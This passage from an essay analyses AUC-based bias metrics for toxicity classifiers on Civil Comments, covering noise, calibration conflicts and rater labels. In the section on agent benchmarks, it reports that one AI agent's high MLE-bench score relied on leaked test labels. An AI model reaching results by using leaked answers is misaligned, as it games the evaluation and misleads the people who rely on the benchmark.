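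The organisers measured accuracy on real tweets and bias on template sentences, whereas Jigsaw measured both on the same comments. They also dropped the power mean. With nine terms and a divisor of 3*N*, a single BPSN AUC of 0.80 among values of 0.95 would lower a system's score by 0.003, less than half the drop in Jigsaw's contest. A system could therefore more easily offset a poor result on one term with small gains on the others.

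*Entropy-based Attention Regularization Frees Unintended Bias Mitigation from Lists* (2022), which proposes a way to reduce bias without a list of identity terms, reuses AMI's 1,908 Italian test sentences together with the 77,000 English ones of Dixon and colleagues. HateXplain, the hate speech benchmark, keeps Jigsaw's power mean and its exponent of −5 but reports a separate result for each of the three AUCs. This is better for research because a reader can see whether the problem is false positives or missed abuse, although the results still don't show which group is affected.

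### AI agents in the same contest

Chan and colleagues at OpenAI included the Jigsaw contest in a benchmark for AI agents. The benchmark gives an agent the description and data of a past Kaggle contest and up to 24 hours to train a model. It then compares the agent's result with the human leaderboard and awards the medal a human team would have received. Of the benchmark's 75 contests, 38 are of medium difficulty, including this one. An experienced engineer should need two to ten hours, excluding training time, to produce a sensible solution to a contest at that level. *MLE-Dojo* (2025), another agent benchmark, also includes the Jigsaw contest.

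For many of the 75 contests, Chan and colleagues had to build new test sets from the training data. For the Jigsaw challenge, they could use the original final test set because its labels were public. Agents therefore face the same 97,320 comments that decided the human ranking, though they have newer technology than the 2019 teams had.

Results across the whole benchmark have improved quickly. In 2024 the best agent, which ran on OpenAI's o1-preview, won medals in 16.9% of its attempts overall and 8.8% of those at medium difficulty. By February 2026, two agents had reached 61.3% on the leaderboard in OpenAI's *MLE-bench*. Another had 77.8%, but its developers acknowledged that it used leaked test labels. In August 2026, Li, Murtadha and colleagues reported in *Praxist* that their own system won medals in 60 of the 75 contests, and that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, won medals in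 55 when running on Claude Opus 4.8.

These rates cover all the contests, so they don't show how well any agent handled identity bias. Even a medal in this contest would be hard to interpret, because the benchmark's grading script is flawed. It rounds every submitted score to 0 or 1, with 0.5 as the cut-off, before calculating any AUC. The nine identities, the exponent and the weights are the same as in 2019, but the AUCs depend on a threshold, which Jigsaw had chosen AUC to avoid.

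Rounding ties all the comments on the same side of the cut-off, so AUC equals the average of the share of toxic comments at or above 0.5 and the share of non-toxic comments below it. In the earlier example of fourteen invented comments, the model ranked all the background comments correctly, for an AUC of 1.0. But one of the four toxic background comments scored only 0.4, so rounding lowers the AUC to 0.875. It also lowers BPSN AUC from 0.75 to 0.54.

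On real comments, the loss from rounding could easily be larger than the spread between 4th and 2,111th place. If a model gives at least 0.5 to 70% of the toxic comments and to 2% of the harmless ones, its overall AUC after rounding is 0.84, however well it ordered the comments before. Even with the best possible cut-off, a model with an AUC of 0.97 before rounding would get about 0.91 afterward, if its toxic and harmless scores follow bell curves of equal width. The human teams, whose scores were not rounded, needed roughly 0.94 for a bronze medal.

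An agent graded this way could match the best human entry of 2019 and still receive no medal. OpenAI lists the crowded leaderboard of Jigsaw's earlier toxicity contest among the benchmark's known problems, but not the rounding in this contest.

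## What harm can good AUC values hide?

Jigsaw's contest rewarded teams only for putting comments in the right order, so a team could have divided all its scores by ten and kept its rank. But a site that flags comments at a fixed threshold also depends on how high the scores are, which AUC doesn't measure.

A model could give 0.05 to every neutral background comment, 0.45 to every neutral comment about deaf people, and 0.9 to every toxic comment. Its overall AUC and all three bias AUCs would be 1.0, because every toxic comment scores higher than every neutral one. Yet a site that flags comments scoring 0.4 or higher would flag every neutral comment about deaf people and no other neutral comment. Scores like these are plausible, since a dictionary-style definition of "Muslim" scored 0.46 in Vasserman's slides.

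At a threshold of 0.5 or 0.8, the same model makes no mistakes. Perfect AUCs guarantee that such a threshold exists, but they don't show where it is. Perspective advised researchers to choose a threshold between 0.7 and 0.9, so this model would cause harm on sites that set unusually low ones, as a forum for children might. The negative AEG would show that scores had shifted, but not by how much.

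*The Misuse of AUC* (Kwegyir-Aggrey, Gerchick and colleagues, 2023) criticizes how courts, child welfare agencies and schools evaluate risk scores. It makes a similar point by halving all the scores of an accurate model. The model's AUC stays at 1, but people end up in the wrong risk categories. In the example above, halving the scores would lower the toxic comments to 0.45. The site that flags at 0.4 would then make no mistakes, while a site that flags at 0.8 would miss every toxic comment. Perspective's users ran a similar risk because Jigsaw retrained the model without version numbers. A new model could match the old one on every AUC and still change which comments a site removed.

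### One BPSN AUC, very different error rates

A BPSN AUC of 0.97 for gay people means that 3% of the pairs are in the wrong order, but it doesn't show how those pairs are spread across the comments. Three different models could all have this AUC. With model A, 3% of the neutral comments about gay people outscore every toxic background comment, and the rest outscore none. With model B, every neutral comment about gay people outscores the mildest 3% of toxic background comments and no others. With model C, the scores of the neutral comments and the toxic background comments follow bell curves of equal width.

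The table gives the FPR for neutral comments about gay people. In each column, the site uses the highest threshold that still catches the stated share of toxic background comments.

| Model, all with a BPSN AUC of 0.97 | Catches 100% | Catches 97% | Catches 90% | Catches 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: a few neutral comments score very high | 3% | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| B: all neutral comments score slightly too high | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
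| C: bell curves | 100% | 22% | 8% | 0.4% |

Model A flags the same few comments on every site that catches any background abuse. Changing the threshold doesn't help the people who wrote them, so a developer would have to retrain the model. Model B flags every comment about gay people on the strictest site but none on a slightly more lenient one, so an operator could fix it by raising the threshold a little.

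BPSN AUC does put a limit on the damage. When a site flags a neutral comment about gay people and misses a toxic background comment, the neutral one must have scored higher, so the pair counts against BPSN AUC. It follows that

FPR for the subgroup × share of toxic background comments missed ≤ 1 − BPSN AUC

If a model has a BPSN AUC of 0.97 and a site using it misses 20% of toxic background comments, the FPR for this group can be at most 15%. Version 6 of Perspective had a BPSN AUC of 0.84 for "gay" on the template sentences, so the limit at the same miss rate would be 80%. The limit is too loose to be useful for a site that catches nearly all toxic comments.

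Comparing groups by their AUCs has the same weakness. *Learning Fair Scoring Functions* (Vogel, Bellet and Clémençon, 2020) analyses a family of fairness conditions that includes equal Subgroup, BPSN and BNSP AUCs. Its argument uses the ROC curve, which plots the share of toxic comments caught against the FPR at every threshold. The AUC is the area under this curve, and two groups can have differently shaped curves with the same area. If the areas are equal, the curves must cross somewhere, so the model treats the groups alike at one threshold, but nobody knows in advance which one.

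In one example, a bank lends to people who score above a threshold. Creditworthy people in two groups are equally likely to outscore a bad borrower, so the AUCs match. But at a threshold of 0.85, the bank rejects 30% of creditworthy people in one group and 60% in the other. The rejection rates are equal only at 0.72, where about a quarter of bad borrowers also get loans.

Vogel and colleagues found a milder version of this in real data. They trained a model on the COMPAS data to give African-Americans and other people nearly equal BPSN AUCs. In the top quarter of the scores, where a court might set its threshold for denying bail, the model still made slightly more errors about African-Americans who had not reoffended than about other people who had not.

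Borkan and colleagues acknowledge this limit in the paper that introduced the metrics. They list the choice of thresholds as further work and warn that measuring bias without a threshold doesn't mean "that all thresholds will have the same results".

### How much of a difference is noise

An AUC from a test set is an estimate, and another sample of comments would give a somewhat different value. Hanley and McNeil (1982), who worked with ratings of 109 CT scans, showed how to predict the size of this error. With *A* for the AUC, *n*⁺ for the number of toxic comments and *n*⁻ for the number of non-toxic ones, their formula for the standard error is

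SE = √( [ *A*(1 − *A*) + (*n*⁺ − 1)(*Q*₁ − *A*²) + (*n*⁻ − 1)(*Q*₂ − *A*²) ] / (*n*⁺*n*⁻) )

where *Q*₁ = *A*/(2 − *A*) and *Q*₂ = 2*A*²/(1 + *A*).

For an AUC of 0.90 from 100 toxic and 400 non-toxic comments, the standard error is 0.021. The 95% interval extends about two standard errors on each side, from 0.86 to 0.94. *The Misuse of AUC* misprints the standard error formula, with the number of positive cases where *n*⁻, the number of negative cases, should be. The misprinted formula gives a standard error of 0.011, about half the correct value.

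Most of the error comes from the small number of toxic comments. Raising the number of non-toxic comments from 400 to 4,000 would hardly change it, while doubling the toxic comments to 200 would reduce it to 0.015. The next table applies the formula to groups of different sizes, assuming a Subgroup AUC of 0.90 for each. The last three rows use the counts for all of Civil Comments.

| Comments about | Toxic | Non-toxic | Standard error | 95% interval |
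|---|---|---|---|---|
| An identity with 100 comments, a quarter toxic | 25 | 75 | 0.043 | 0.82 to 0.98 |
| Heterosexual people | 294 | 997 | 0.012 | 0.88 to 0.92 |
| Transgender people | 532 | 1,967 | 0.009 | 0.88 to 0.92 |
| Gay people | 3,121 | 7,876 | 0.004 | 0.89 to 0.91 |

The first row matters for Borkan and colleagues' comparison of Perspective's versions on short comments, which included every identity with more than 100 such comments. They published each AUC without a confidence interval. A difference of 0.05 in Subgroup AUC between two of the smallest groups could easily be noise. The rise in BPSN AUC for "gay" on the template sentences, from 0.57 to 0.84, is far too large to dismiss as noise.

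Other published differences are much smaller. The training methods that Nanda and colleagues tested differed by at most 0.007 in overall AUC, and Jigsaw's large and small models differed by 0.005. These differences come from large test sets and may well be real. But detecting a difference of 0.007 between the Subgroup AUCs of two identities would take about 7,000 toxic comments about each, more than twice as many as Civil Comments has about gay people.

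BPSN AUC is usually less noisy than Subgroup AUC because it replaces the subgroup's few toxic comments with the many toxic comments in the background. With 400 non-toxic subgroup comments and 7,000 toxic background comments, the standard error at an AUC of 0.90 would be between 0.005 and 0.01. The exact value depends on the shape of the score distributions, and Hanley and McNeil's formula relies on an assumption about that shape.

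A bootstrap interval avoids that assumption and should be published with these metrics. The researcher draws comments at random from each of the two sets that the AUC compares, putting each comment back after drawing it, until the new sets are as large as the originals. The researcher does this 1,000 times, calculating the AUC each time, and the interval is the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) also uses 1,000 resamples, for medical models, but draws each one from the subgroup as a whole and skips any that have no AUC because they contain only positive or only negative cases. *meval* (2025), a statistical toolbox, avoids this problem by drawing positive and negative examples separately when there are few of them.

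To compare two models, the researcher should score the same resampled comments with both and record the difference in AUC, because much of the sampling error then cancels out. Template sentences built from the same phrase aren't independent evidence, so it is better to resample phrases, keeping all the sentences built from each phrase together.

*Model-based metrics* (2021) found that bootstrap intervals had about the right width for AUC but were too narrow for FPR. Bootstrap intervals can also fail for AUC. If every toxic comment in a tiny sample scores higher than every non-toxic one, the same is true in every resample, so the interval runs from 1.0 to 1.0. Hanley and McNeil's formula also gives a standard error of zero in this case.

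Testing many groups also makes chance errors more likely. Jigsaw's contest used 27 bias AUCs, and if each had an independent 95% interval, one or two of the intervals would be expected to miss the true value by chance. To account for this problem, the clinical study applies a Bonferroni correction, which requires stronger evidence for each difference as the number of comparisons grows.

### Rare terms and combined identities

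A broad category such as "homosexual, gay or lesbian" can have a good BPSN AUC even if the model handles one term badly, because the AUC is an average over all the category's neutral comments. Broad categories are still worth testing because larger groups have less sampling error, and because they include comments that a list of terms would miss, such as those about "same-sex marriage".

On the template sentences, version 6 of Perspective had a BPSN AUC of 0.98 for "lesbian", 0.91 for "homosexual" and 0.84 for "gay". All three terms appear in the same phrases, so a category combining them would have a BPSN AUC of about 0.91. That value would hide the fact that "gay" had eight times as many wrongly ranked pairs as "lesbian".

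In real comments, common terms dominate a category's average. Suppose 95% of the neutral comments in a category use familiar wording, with a BPSN AUC of 0.97, and 5% use a rarer term, on which the model does no better than chance. The category's BPSN AUC is 0.95, only about 0.02 lower than without the rarer term. In a small test set, nobody could distinguish that drop from sampling error. This could affect deaf people, because the raters of Civil Comments had no separate option for them, only broader ones such as physical disability and "other disability".

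A good AUC for one identity can also hide false positives on comments that mention two. Suppose a model gives neutral comments a score of 0.1 and adds 0.25 for each identity mentioned, while toxic background comments score 0.5. A neutral comment that mentions only women scores 0.35, but one about Black women scores 0.6, higher than the toxic comments. If 5% of the neutral comments about women also mention Black people, and the rest mention no other identity, the BPSN AUC is 0.95 for women and 0 for Black women. A well-known false positive from 2017, "I am a gay black woman", mentioned three identities.

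Testing every combination isn't practical. The contest's nine identities alone form 36 pairs and 84 groups of three, many with hardly any comments. *meval* therefore lets users set a minimum group size and a maximum number of identities to combine. These limits make the results more reliable but leave the smallest groups untested.

*The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) recommends confidence intervals for such groups instead of single values, and its experiments suggest that metrics based on statistical tests encourage developers to collect more data. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) warns that even bootstrap intervals can be off-centre and too narrow for small combined groups. Its evidence covers differences in error rates and similar measures, not AUC, but the same shortage of examples affects AUC.

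### The case for measuring without a threshold

An operator with a fixed threshold can avoid much of this uncertainty by measuring error rates at that threshold. Jigsaw couldn't do that for every site that used its scores, so Borkan and colleagues chose metrics that don't need a threshold.

Kallus and Zhou make the more general point that officials and companies often use risk scores to rank people or decide how much of something they get, rather than to sort them into two classes. Hospitals use scores to prioritise patients, lenders to set interest rates and cities to decide which buildings to inspect first. For these uses, it matters a great deal whether a model ranks one group's members too high or too low.

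In *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) decide when AUC is appropriate by asking whether the operator knows the threshold in advance, and whether each decision is independent or has to fit within a fixed quota. AUC suits an operator with a quota of unknown size, which is roughly the position of a newsroom whose moderators can review only so many comments a day. Software that flags every comment scoring above 0.8 makes independent decisions at a known threshold, so an error measure at that threshold suits it better.

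Even when a model is only used to sort comments, AUC can miss harm because it ignores how neutral comments rank against each other. A newsroom that used the model from the start of this section and approved the lowest-scoring comments first would publish neutral comments about deaf people after all other neutral comments, even though every AUC is 1.0.

For independent decisions with an uncertain threshold, Flores and colleagues prefer measures such as the Brier score, the average squared difference between a model's score and the label (1 for toxic, 0 for non-toxic). In the same example, the Brier score would be 0.0025 for neutral background comments and about 0.20 for neutral comments about deaf people, so the fault would be obvious. The researchers also derive a version limited to the range of thresholds an operator might use. Between 0.7 and 0.9, it would show no errors for this model,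 which is correct because no site using a threshold in that range would make a mistake.

Measures such as the Brier score assume that operators treat a model's score as a probability. This is a problem for Perspective because Jigsaw normalised its scores to a collection in which half the comments were toxic. On a site where a smaller share of comments is toxic, the Brier score would penalise Perspective partly for that choice of scale.

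Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues go further and argue that AUC-based evaluations are often invalid for high-stakes decisions. One of their cases is PATTERN, a tool the US Department of Justice uses to estimate whether people will be rearrested or returned to custody after leaving federal prison. Its risk categories affect who can earn credits towards earlier release. In 2020 the department cited nearly equal AUCs for different racial groups as evidence that the tool was neutral. It also changed the thresholds between the categories several times, partly to reduce racial disparities. Those changes would not have affected the AUCs.

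The department made the mistake of comparing AUCs calculated within each group. BPSN and BNSP AUC avoid this by comparing scores across groups. But the criticism about thresholds applies to Jigsaw's metrics too. A site can't use an AUC to decide how many harmless comments it should flag to catch one more insult, because that is a policy question.

Baker, Bosch and colleagues replied in *On Fixing the Right Problems in Predictive Analytics* (2024) that most of these objections apply to any metric used alone. *The Misuse of AUC* repeatedly compares AUC with accuracy, the share of decisions that are correct. In one example, a model with an AUC of 0.64 gets 80% of its decisions right, and one with an AUC of 0.84 gets 60% right. Baker and colleagues call accuracy a poor standard because it depends on the base rate and treats false positives and false negatives as equally bad. On Civil Comments,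 where 8% of comments are toxic, a model that flagged nothing would be 92% accurate.

They also wrongly claim that AUC has an advantage over accuracy because only AUC has a formula for its confidence interval. Accuracy is a simple proportion, and *meval* computes its confidence interval with a standard formula, the Wilson interval.

Baker and colleagues' better argument is that even an operator with one threshold should care about the thresholds near it, because the comments a site receives will differ from the test data. They suggest partial AUC, which uses only a chosen part of the ROC curve. Flores and colleagues are less enthusiastic, because such attempts have not had a clear interpretation in terms of the harm that decisions cause. Baker and colleagues also mention ABROCA, which adds up the gaps between two groups' ROC curves without letting gaps in opposite directions cancel out. It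 would detect a difference like the one in the bank example, where the curves cross but the areas are equal.

Both sides agree that AUC shouldn't be the only test. For toxicity models, the argument for AUC applies most strongly to the company that supplies the scores, because it can't check every threshold its customers might choose. A site that flags comments at 0.4 only needs to check that threshold.

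## Does a low BPSN AUC always mean the model is at fault?

A model whose scores are correct can still have a low BPSN AUC. Comments that mention gay people are toxic more often than other comments, and a model that takes this into account gives higher scores even to the harmless ones, which lowers its BPSN AUC.

### A calibrated model with a low BPSN AUC

A model is calibrated if each score matches how often comments with that score are toxic. For example, about 30% of comments scored 0.3 are toxic. If this holds separately for the comments about each identity, the model is calibrated within groups, and a moderator can read a score of 0.3 the same way whichever identity the comment is about.

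Borkan and colleagues report that 8.00% of all comments in Civil Comments are labeled toxic, compared with 28.38% of those that mention gay people. *A benchmark for toxic comment classification on Civil Comments dataset* (2023) describes a slightly larger version of the data, with an overall rate of 7.99%. In the argument below, these labels are assumed to be correct.

The following illustration combines the real base rates with invented evidence from the text. Suppose a calibrated model separates toxic from harmless wording equally well in comments about gay people and in all other comments, and also uses the base rates. By Bayes' rule, its score for a comment has two parts:

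log-odds of toxic = log-odds of the base rate + log-likelihood ratio of the text

The log-odds of a probability *p* are ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). The log-likelihood ratio measures how much more likely the wording is in a toxic comment than in a harmless one. The log-odds are −2.442 for a base rate of 8% and −0.926 for 28.38%, so the model adds about 1.52 to the log-odds of every comment about gay people, regardless of its wording.

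Let the log-likelihood ratio follow a bell curve with a variance of 6.25, centred on +3.125 for toxic comments and −3.125 for harmless ones. An AUC between two such sets is Φ(difference in means / √(sum of variances)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The square root here is 3.54, so

Subgroup AUC = Φ(6.25 / 3.54) = 0.96
BPSN AUC = Φ((6.25 − 1.52) / 3.54) = 0.91
BNSP AUC = Φ((6.25 + 1.52) / 3.54) = 0.99

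The same calculation with Borkan and colleagues' base rates for other identities gives lower BPSN AUCs as the base rate rises:

| Comments about | Base rate | Added to log-odds | BPSN AUC | BNSP AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 13.68% | 0.60 | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| Transgender people | 21.29% | 1.13 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| Heterosexual people | 22.77% | 1.22 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| Gay people | 28.38% | 1.52 | 0.91 | 0.99 |

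By Borkan and colleagues' standard, these differences between groups probably mean the model is biased against gay people, even though all its probabilities are correct. Rescaling the scores, as Jigsaw did for Perspective, wouldn't remove this conflict.

The effect on a single comment can be large. If the wording of a comment about football justifies a score of 0.30, equally strong evidence in a comment about gay people justifies 0.66. At a threshold of 0.5, the model flags 5.3% of harmless comments about gay people and 1.3% of other harmless comments. It misses 19% of toxic comments about gay people and 39% of other toxic comments.

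### Why calibration and equal error rates conflict

The conflict doesn't depend on the scores following bell curves. In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) considered three conditions that people might expect a fair score to meet: it is calibrated within each group, harmless cases have the same average score in both groups, and toxic cases also have the same average score in both groups. They proved that all three can hold only if the groups have equal base rates or the model predicts perfectly.

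The proof is short. In a calibrated group, the average score equals the base rate *b*. If harmless comments average *x* and toxic comments average *y*, then

(1 − *b*)*x* + *by* = *b*

Two different base rates give two lines that cross only at *x* = 0 and *y* = 1, where the model makes no mistakes. If toxic comments instead have an average score of 0.7 in both groups, then with the Civil Comments base rates, harmless comments must average 0.03 overall and 0.12 when they mention gay people. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a score can come close to meeting all three conditions only if base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect.

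Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, derived a similar result for decisions at a threshold:

FPR = *b*/(1 − *b*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Suppose that in every group the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flagged comments that are toxic, is 80%, and the false negative rate (FNR), the share of toxic comments the site misses, is 30%. The false positive rate (FPR) is then 1.5% at the overall base rate, 2.8% for comments about women, 4.7% for transgender people and 6.9% for gay people.

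To bring the last figure down to 1.5% with the same PPV, the site would have to miss about 85% of toxic comments about gay people. It could instead keep both error rates equal and let the PPV vary, in which case about 95% of flagged comments about gay people would be toxic. Chouldechova suggests that letting the PPV vary may be preferable in at least some cases.

Chouldechova studied COMPAS, a tool for predicting reoffending. In the data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. A high-risk label was about equally reliable for both groups, which the tool's maker cited in its defence. Because the groups reoffended at different rates, this meant that the false positive and false negative rates ProPublica complained about could not both be equal across the groups.

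These theorems concern average scores and error rates, but Jigsaw's metrics are based on the same standard. Borkan and colleagues define fairness as something close to equal error rates. Vogel and colleagues show that all the AUC conditions they study hold whenever toxic comments have the same score distribution in both groups and harmless comments do too. A calibrated model generally can't match both distributions across groups when base rates differ. It could still have equal BPSN AUCs if it happened to separate toxic from harmless comments better in the group with the higher base rate.

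### The same conflict in xAUC

Kallus and Zhou call their cross-group metric xAUC. For groups *a* and *b*,

xAUC(*a*, *b*) = P(a positive case from *a* scores higher than a negative case from *b*)

If *a* is the background and *b* is the subgroup, this cross-group AUC is the BPSN AUC. Swapping the two gives the BNSP AUC. The COMPAS model was well calibrated for both Black and white people, yet its cross-group AUCs were 0.60 and 0.81, so the pattern in the illustration also occurs in real data.

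Kallus and Zhou caution that base rates affect what such a gap means. Calling it unfair requires believing that a random innocent person from either group should face a similar risk of being misranked against a guilty person from the other, however common guilt is in each group. For comments, this means believing that a harmless comment about gay people should be no more likely than any other harmless comment to outscore an insult.

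They also doubt that developers should adjust risk scores to close the gap. In their test, transforming the disadvantaged group's scores until both COMPAS values were about 0.72 lowered overall AUC from 0.743 to 0.730. *Stochastic Methods for AUC Optimization subject to AUC-based Fairness Constraints* (2022) later listed the difference between BPSN and BNSP AUC among the quantities that a developer can limit while training a model. In the illustration, closing that gap would mean removing the 1.52.

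### Should a comment's score include the base rate?

The argument for including the base rate is that it is real information. In the illustration, if the model ignored it, comments about gay people that scored 0.30 would be toxic 66% of the time. Among the 10,997 comments about gay people in Civil Comments, ignoring the base rate at a threshold of 0.5 would avoid flagging about 310 harmless ones but let through about 630 more toxic ones. Some of those would be attacks on gay people, so the change could hurt the people it was meant to help. Kleinberg and colleagues add that uncalibrated scores give decision-makers a reason to treat the groups differently. For example, a moderator who noticed that comments scoring 0.30 were usually toxic when they mentioned gay people would start reading those comments more harshly.

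Developers also tend to get calibration without trying. In *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning*, Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt (2018) proved that, under reasonable conditions, a model trained only for accuracy gets closer to calibration within groups as it improves, and further from equal score distributions. But they considered calibration enough only for people who are comfortable using machine learning without constraints in the application at hand.

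The opposing argument is that a comment should be judged by what it says. A gay man who writes a harmless comment about his marriage has done nothing to deserve a higher score. The base rate is high partly because other people attack gay people, so calibration raises his score because of abuse aimed at him. I think this objection is stronger here than in criminal justice, where the base rate for Black defendants at least measures the behaviour of Black defendants. The base rate for "gay" covers comments by anyone who mentions gay people, including those who hate them.

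But attacks on the group only partly explain a high base rate. *Quantifying disparities in intimate partner violence* (2021), which also uses Civil Comments, points out that a toxic comment labelled with an identity isn't necessarily toxic towards that identity. Of the comments about heterosexual people, 22.77% are toxic, and I doubt that most of those attack straight people. Many probably come from arguments about gay people. Even so, someone who politely discusses a contentious subject has as much reason to object to a higher score as a member of an abused group.

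Base rates also vary between sites. The 28.38% comes from news comments, and a forum for gay people might have a rate of 8%. On that forum, the model in the illustration would give 0.66 to comments with only a 30% chance of being toxic. A company that supplies scores to hundreds of sites can't build in a base rate that is right for all of them, so I think a general-purpose score shouldn't include one. A single site with good data of its own has a better case for using its base rates.

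Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), however, argue in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* that equal performance across groups is an unreliable measure of fairness even when the data represent the population well. The illustration matches one of their settings, label shift, in which the groups differ in how often the outcome occurs but examples with the same outcome look alike in both groups. In this setting, the best possible model that takes group membership as an input is calibrated within groups but generally has unequal error rates. A model without that input has equal error rates but isn't calibrated within groups.

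A lender can choose between these models by including or omitting a column of its data. A toxicity model has no such column because the identity is in the text, and removing the word can change what the comment means. Pfohl and colleagues would keep comparisons between groups, but they recommend stating how the groups are thought to differ and adding tests that control for those differences. However, they assume that accurate prediction for every group serves fairness, and people who want comments judged only by what they say dispute that assumption.

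### How much base rates can explain

A higher base rate affects the metrics in the same way as any other upward shift in scores, with both Average Equality Gaps above 0. But the size of the shift is limited, so a developer can check whether it accounts for a low BPSN AUC.

A difference in base rates doesn't explain why the first version of Perspective had a BPSN AUC of only 0.43 for "homosexual" on template sentences. In the Wikipedia comments, 34.4% of those with the word were toxic, compared with 9.6% overall, a difference of 1.60 in log-odds. If scores follow bell curves as in the illustration, a model with that version's Subgroup AUC of 0.98 would still have a BPSN AUC of about 0.95 after the scores of comments with the word shifted up by that amount. Base rates also can't explain the results on real comments, where the positive AEGs tended to be below 0.

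Calibration within a group doesn't prove that a model is sound either. A model that gave every comment about gay people a score of 0.2838 would be perfectly calibrated for that group, but its Subgroup AUC would be 0.5. Base rates matter most when the wording is ambiguous, so they matter less for a clear statement like "I am a gay man".

*Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention* tests the trade-off on Civil Comments with a compact version of BERT. With ordinary training, BPSN AUC for gay people was 0.80. Subgroup AUC was 0.85, compared with 0.94 overall, so the model was also worse at separating toxic from harmless comments about this group, which the group's base rate of toxic comments can't cause.

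The paper also concludes that the ordinary model was miscalibrated on all eight identities tested, which I find less convincing. The paper's measure sorts comments into 15 score bands and averages the absolute gaps between the score and the share of comments that are toxic, so random error counts as miscalibration. Miscalibration exceeded the background level most for Jewish people, with a sample of 83 comments, and least for women, with a sample of 566. Small samples could have produced much of that pattern.

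The experiment with weights is more informative. The weights make toxic and harmless comments about each identity count about equally in training, which largely removes the effect of the base rate. BPSN AUC rose for all eight identities, reaching 0.92 for gay people, while Subgroup AUC hardly changed. BNSP AUC fell for all four identities with enough toxic comments to measure it, from 0.95 to 0.85 for women. The excess calibration error grew from 0.09 to 0.15 for gay people and from 0.08 to 0.23 for white people. Sample size can't explain that increase, because the test comments were the same. The weighted model also gave scores above 0.9 to about six harmless comments about gay people (6%), while the ordinary model gave none a score that high.

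## Do the labels and identity annotations support the measurement?

The previous section took the toxicity labels in Civil Comments as correct. Borkan and colleagues also assume that the test set has reliable labels for every group, and they warn that this doesn't hold in every use. If raters mark harmless comments about gay people as toxic, a model that repeats their mistake can get a perfect BPSN AUC, because the metric leaves out comments about the group that are labeled toxic.

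A hypothetical test set has 140 comments about gay people, 100 of them harmless and 40 abusive. Raters label all 40 abusive comments toxic, along with 30 of the harmless ones. Model A, trained on these raters' labels, gives a toxicity score of 0.9 to all 70 comments they labeled toxic. Model B gives 0.9 only to the 40 abusive ones. Both models give 0.1 to the remaining comments about gay people, 0.8 to toxic background comments and 0.1 to harmless background comments.

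| | Model A, raters' labels | Model B, raters' labels | Model A, correct labels | Model B, correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subgroup AUC | 1.0 | 0.79 | 0.85 | 1.0 |
| BPSN AUC | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.70 | 1.0 |
| BNSP AUC | 1.0 | 0.79 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

When evaluated against the raters' labels, model A is perfect and model B seems to miss a lot of abuse of gay people. A developer who trusted these results would release model A, which has the false positives.

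Raters can also miss abuse. Suppose a tenth of the comments about gay people that they label harmless are really attacks, and a model correctly scores these the same as other toxic comments and makes no mistakes elsewhere. Its BPSN AUC is then 0.95, and the missing 0.05 looks like a small problem with false positives.

Borkan and colleagues tried to limit the effect of labeling errors by also testing on template sentences, whose labels follow from how they were written, and by having several raters judge each real comment. Extra raters help when the errors are random, but not when most raters misread a comment in the same way.

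### How Jigsaw labelled the comments

Civil Comments was a commenting plugin that about 50 English-language news sites used between 2015 and 2017. When it shut down, its owners released the public comments, and Jigsaw paid crowd-workers to label them. Raters saw Jigsaw's usual definition of toxicity and labeled each comment "Very Toxic", "Toxic", "Hard to Say" or "Not Toxic".

Each comment's label is the fraction of its raters who called it toxic. In *Bias Discovery Within Human Raters*, Marchiori Manerba, Guidotti and colleagues (2022) count 15.9 million judgements by 8,899 raters on the 1.8 million training comments, an average of nearly nine per comment. Most comments had only four or six raters, according to Nanda and colleagues. The average is higher because some comments had hundreds or even thousands.

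With so few raters, a comment's label depends partly on chance. At the cut-off of 0.5, two votes out of four are enough to label a comment toxic. Suppose 30% of all potential raters would call a comment toxic. Four randomly chosen raters would label it toxic 35% of the time, six would do so 26% of the time, and ten 15%. If a tie counted as non-toxic, the figure for four raters would be 8%.

These errors lower the AUCs even for a model that agrees perfectly with the average reader. They should be most common in comments that people disagree about. If people disagree more about comments on identity than about comments on football, the AUCs for identity comments will be lower for a reason unrelated to the model.

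Raters also judged each comment without seeing the one it replied to, according to the data description from TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library. Without that context, a sarcastic reply to a bigot can look like bigotry. TensorFlow also distributes 9,969 comments that raters labelled with the earlier comment visible.

### Which comments have identity labels

For some of the comments, raters also answered questions such as "What genders are mentioned in this comment?" and picked every option that applied:

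| Question about | Options |
|---|---|
| Gender | male, female, transgender, other |
| Sexual orientation | heterosexual, homosexual, bisexual, other |
| Religion | Christian, Jewish, Muslim, Hindu, Buddhist, atheist, other |
| Race or ethnicity | Black, White, Asian, Latino, other |
| Disability | physical, intellectual or learning, psychiatric or mental illness, other |

Borkan and colleagues leave "Asian" out of their printed list, but it appears in their results and in the released data. The identity labels are also fractions, based on about six judgements per comment.

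Sources disagree about how many comments have identity labels. Borkan and colleagues give 450,000, while Vasserman's slides give about 360,000. The released data support the higher figure, with 405,130 labelled comments in the training set and 42,870 in the two test sets, or 448,000 in all. The slides don't explain the lower number, but it may be an interim count, since Jigsaw added labels in stages and its first release had about 250,000, according to VentureBeat.

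Only some of the labelled comments were chosen at random. Marchiori Manerba and colleagues describe a random set of about 250,000 comments and a second set of similar size. To ensure that raters saw mentions of identities often enough, Jigsaw found the second set by matching words and by using models trained on earlier identity labels.

A search of this kind finds "gay" more easily than a man's passing reference to his husband. The subgroup therefore probably contains too many comments that name the group, which are the most likely to get a high toxicity score from a model that reacts to the word. Suppose 80% of harmless comments about gay people name the group and have a BPSN AUC of 0.90, while the other 20% only imply it and have a BPSN AUC of 0.98. The BPSN AUC for all harmless comments about gay people is then 0.916. If 95% of the harmless comments in the sample name the group, the measured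 value is 0.904.

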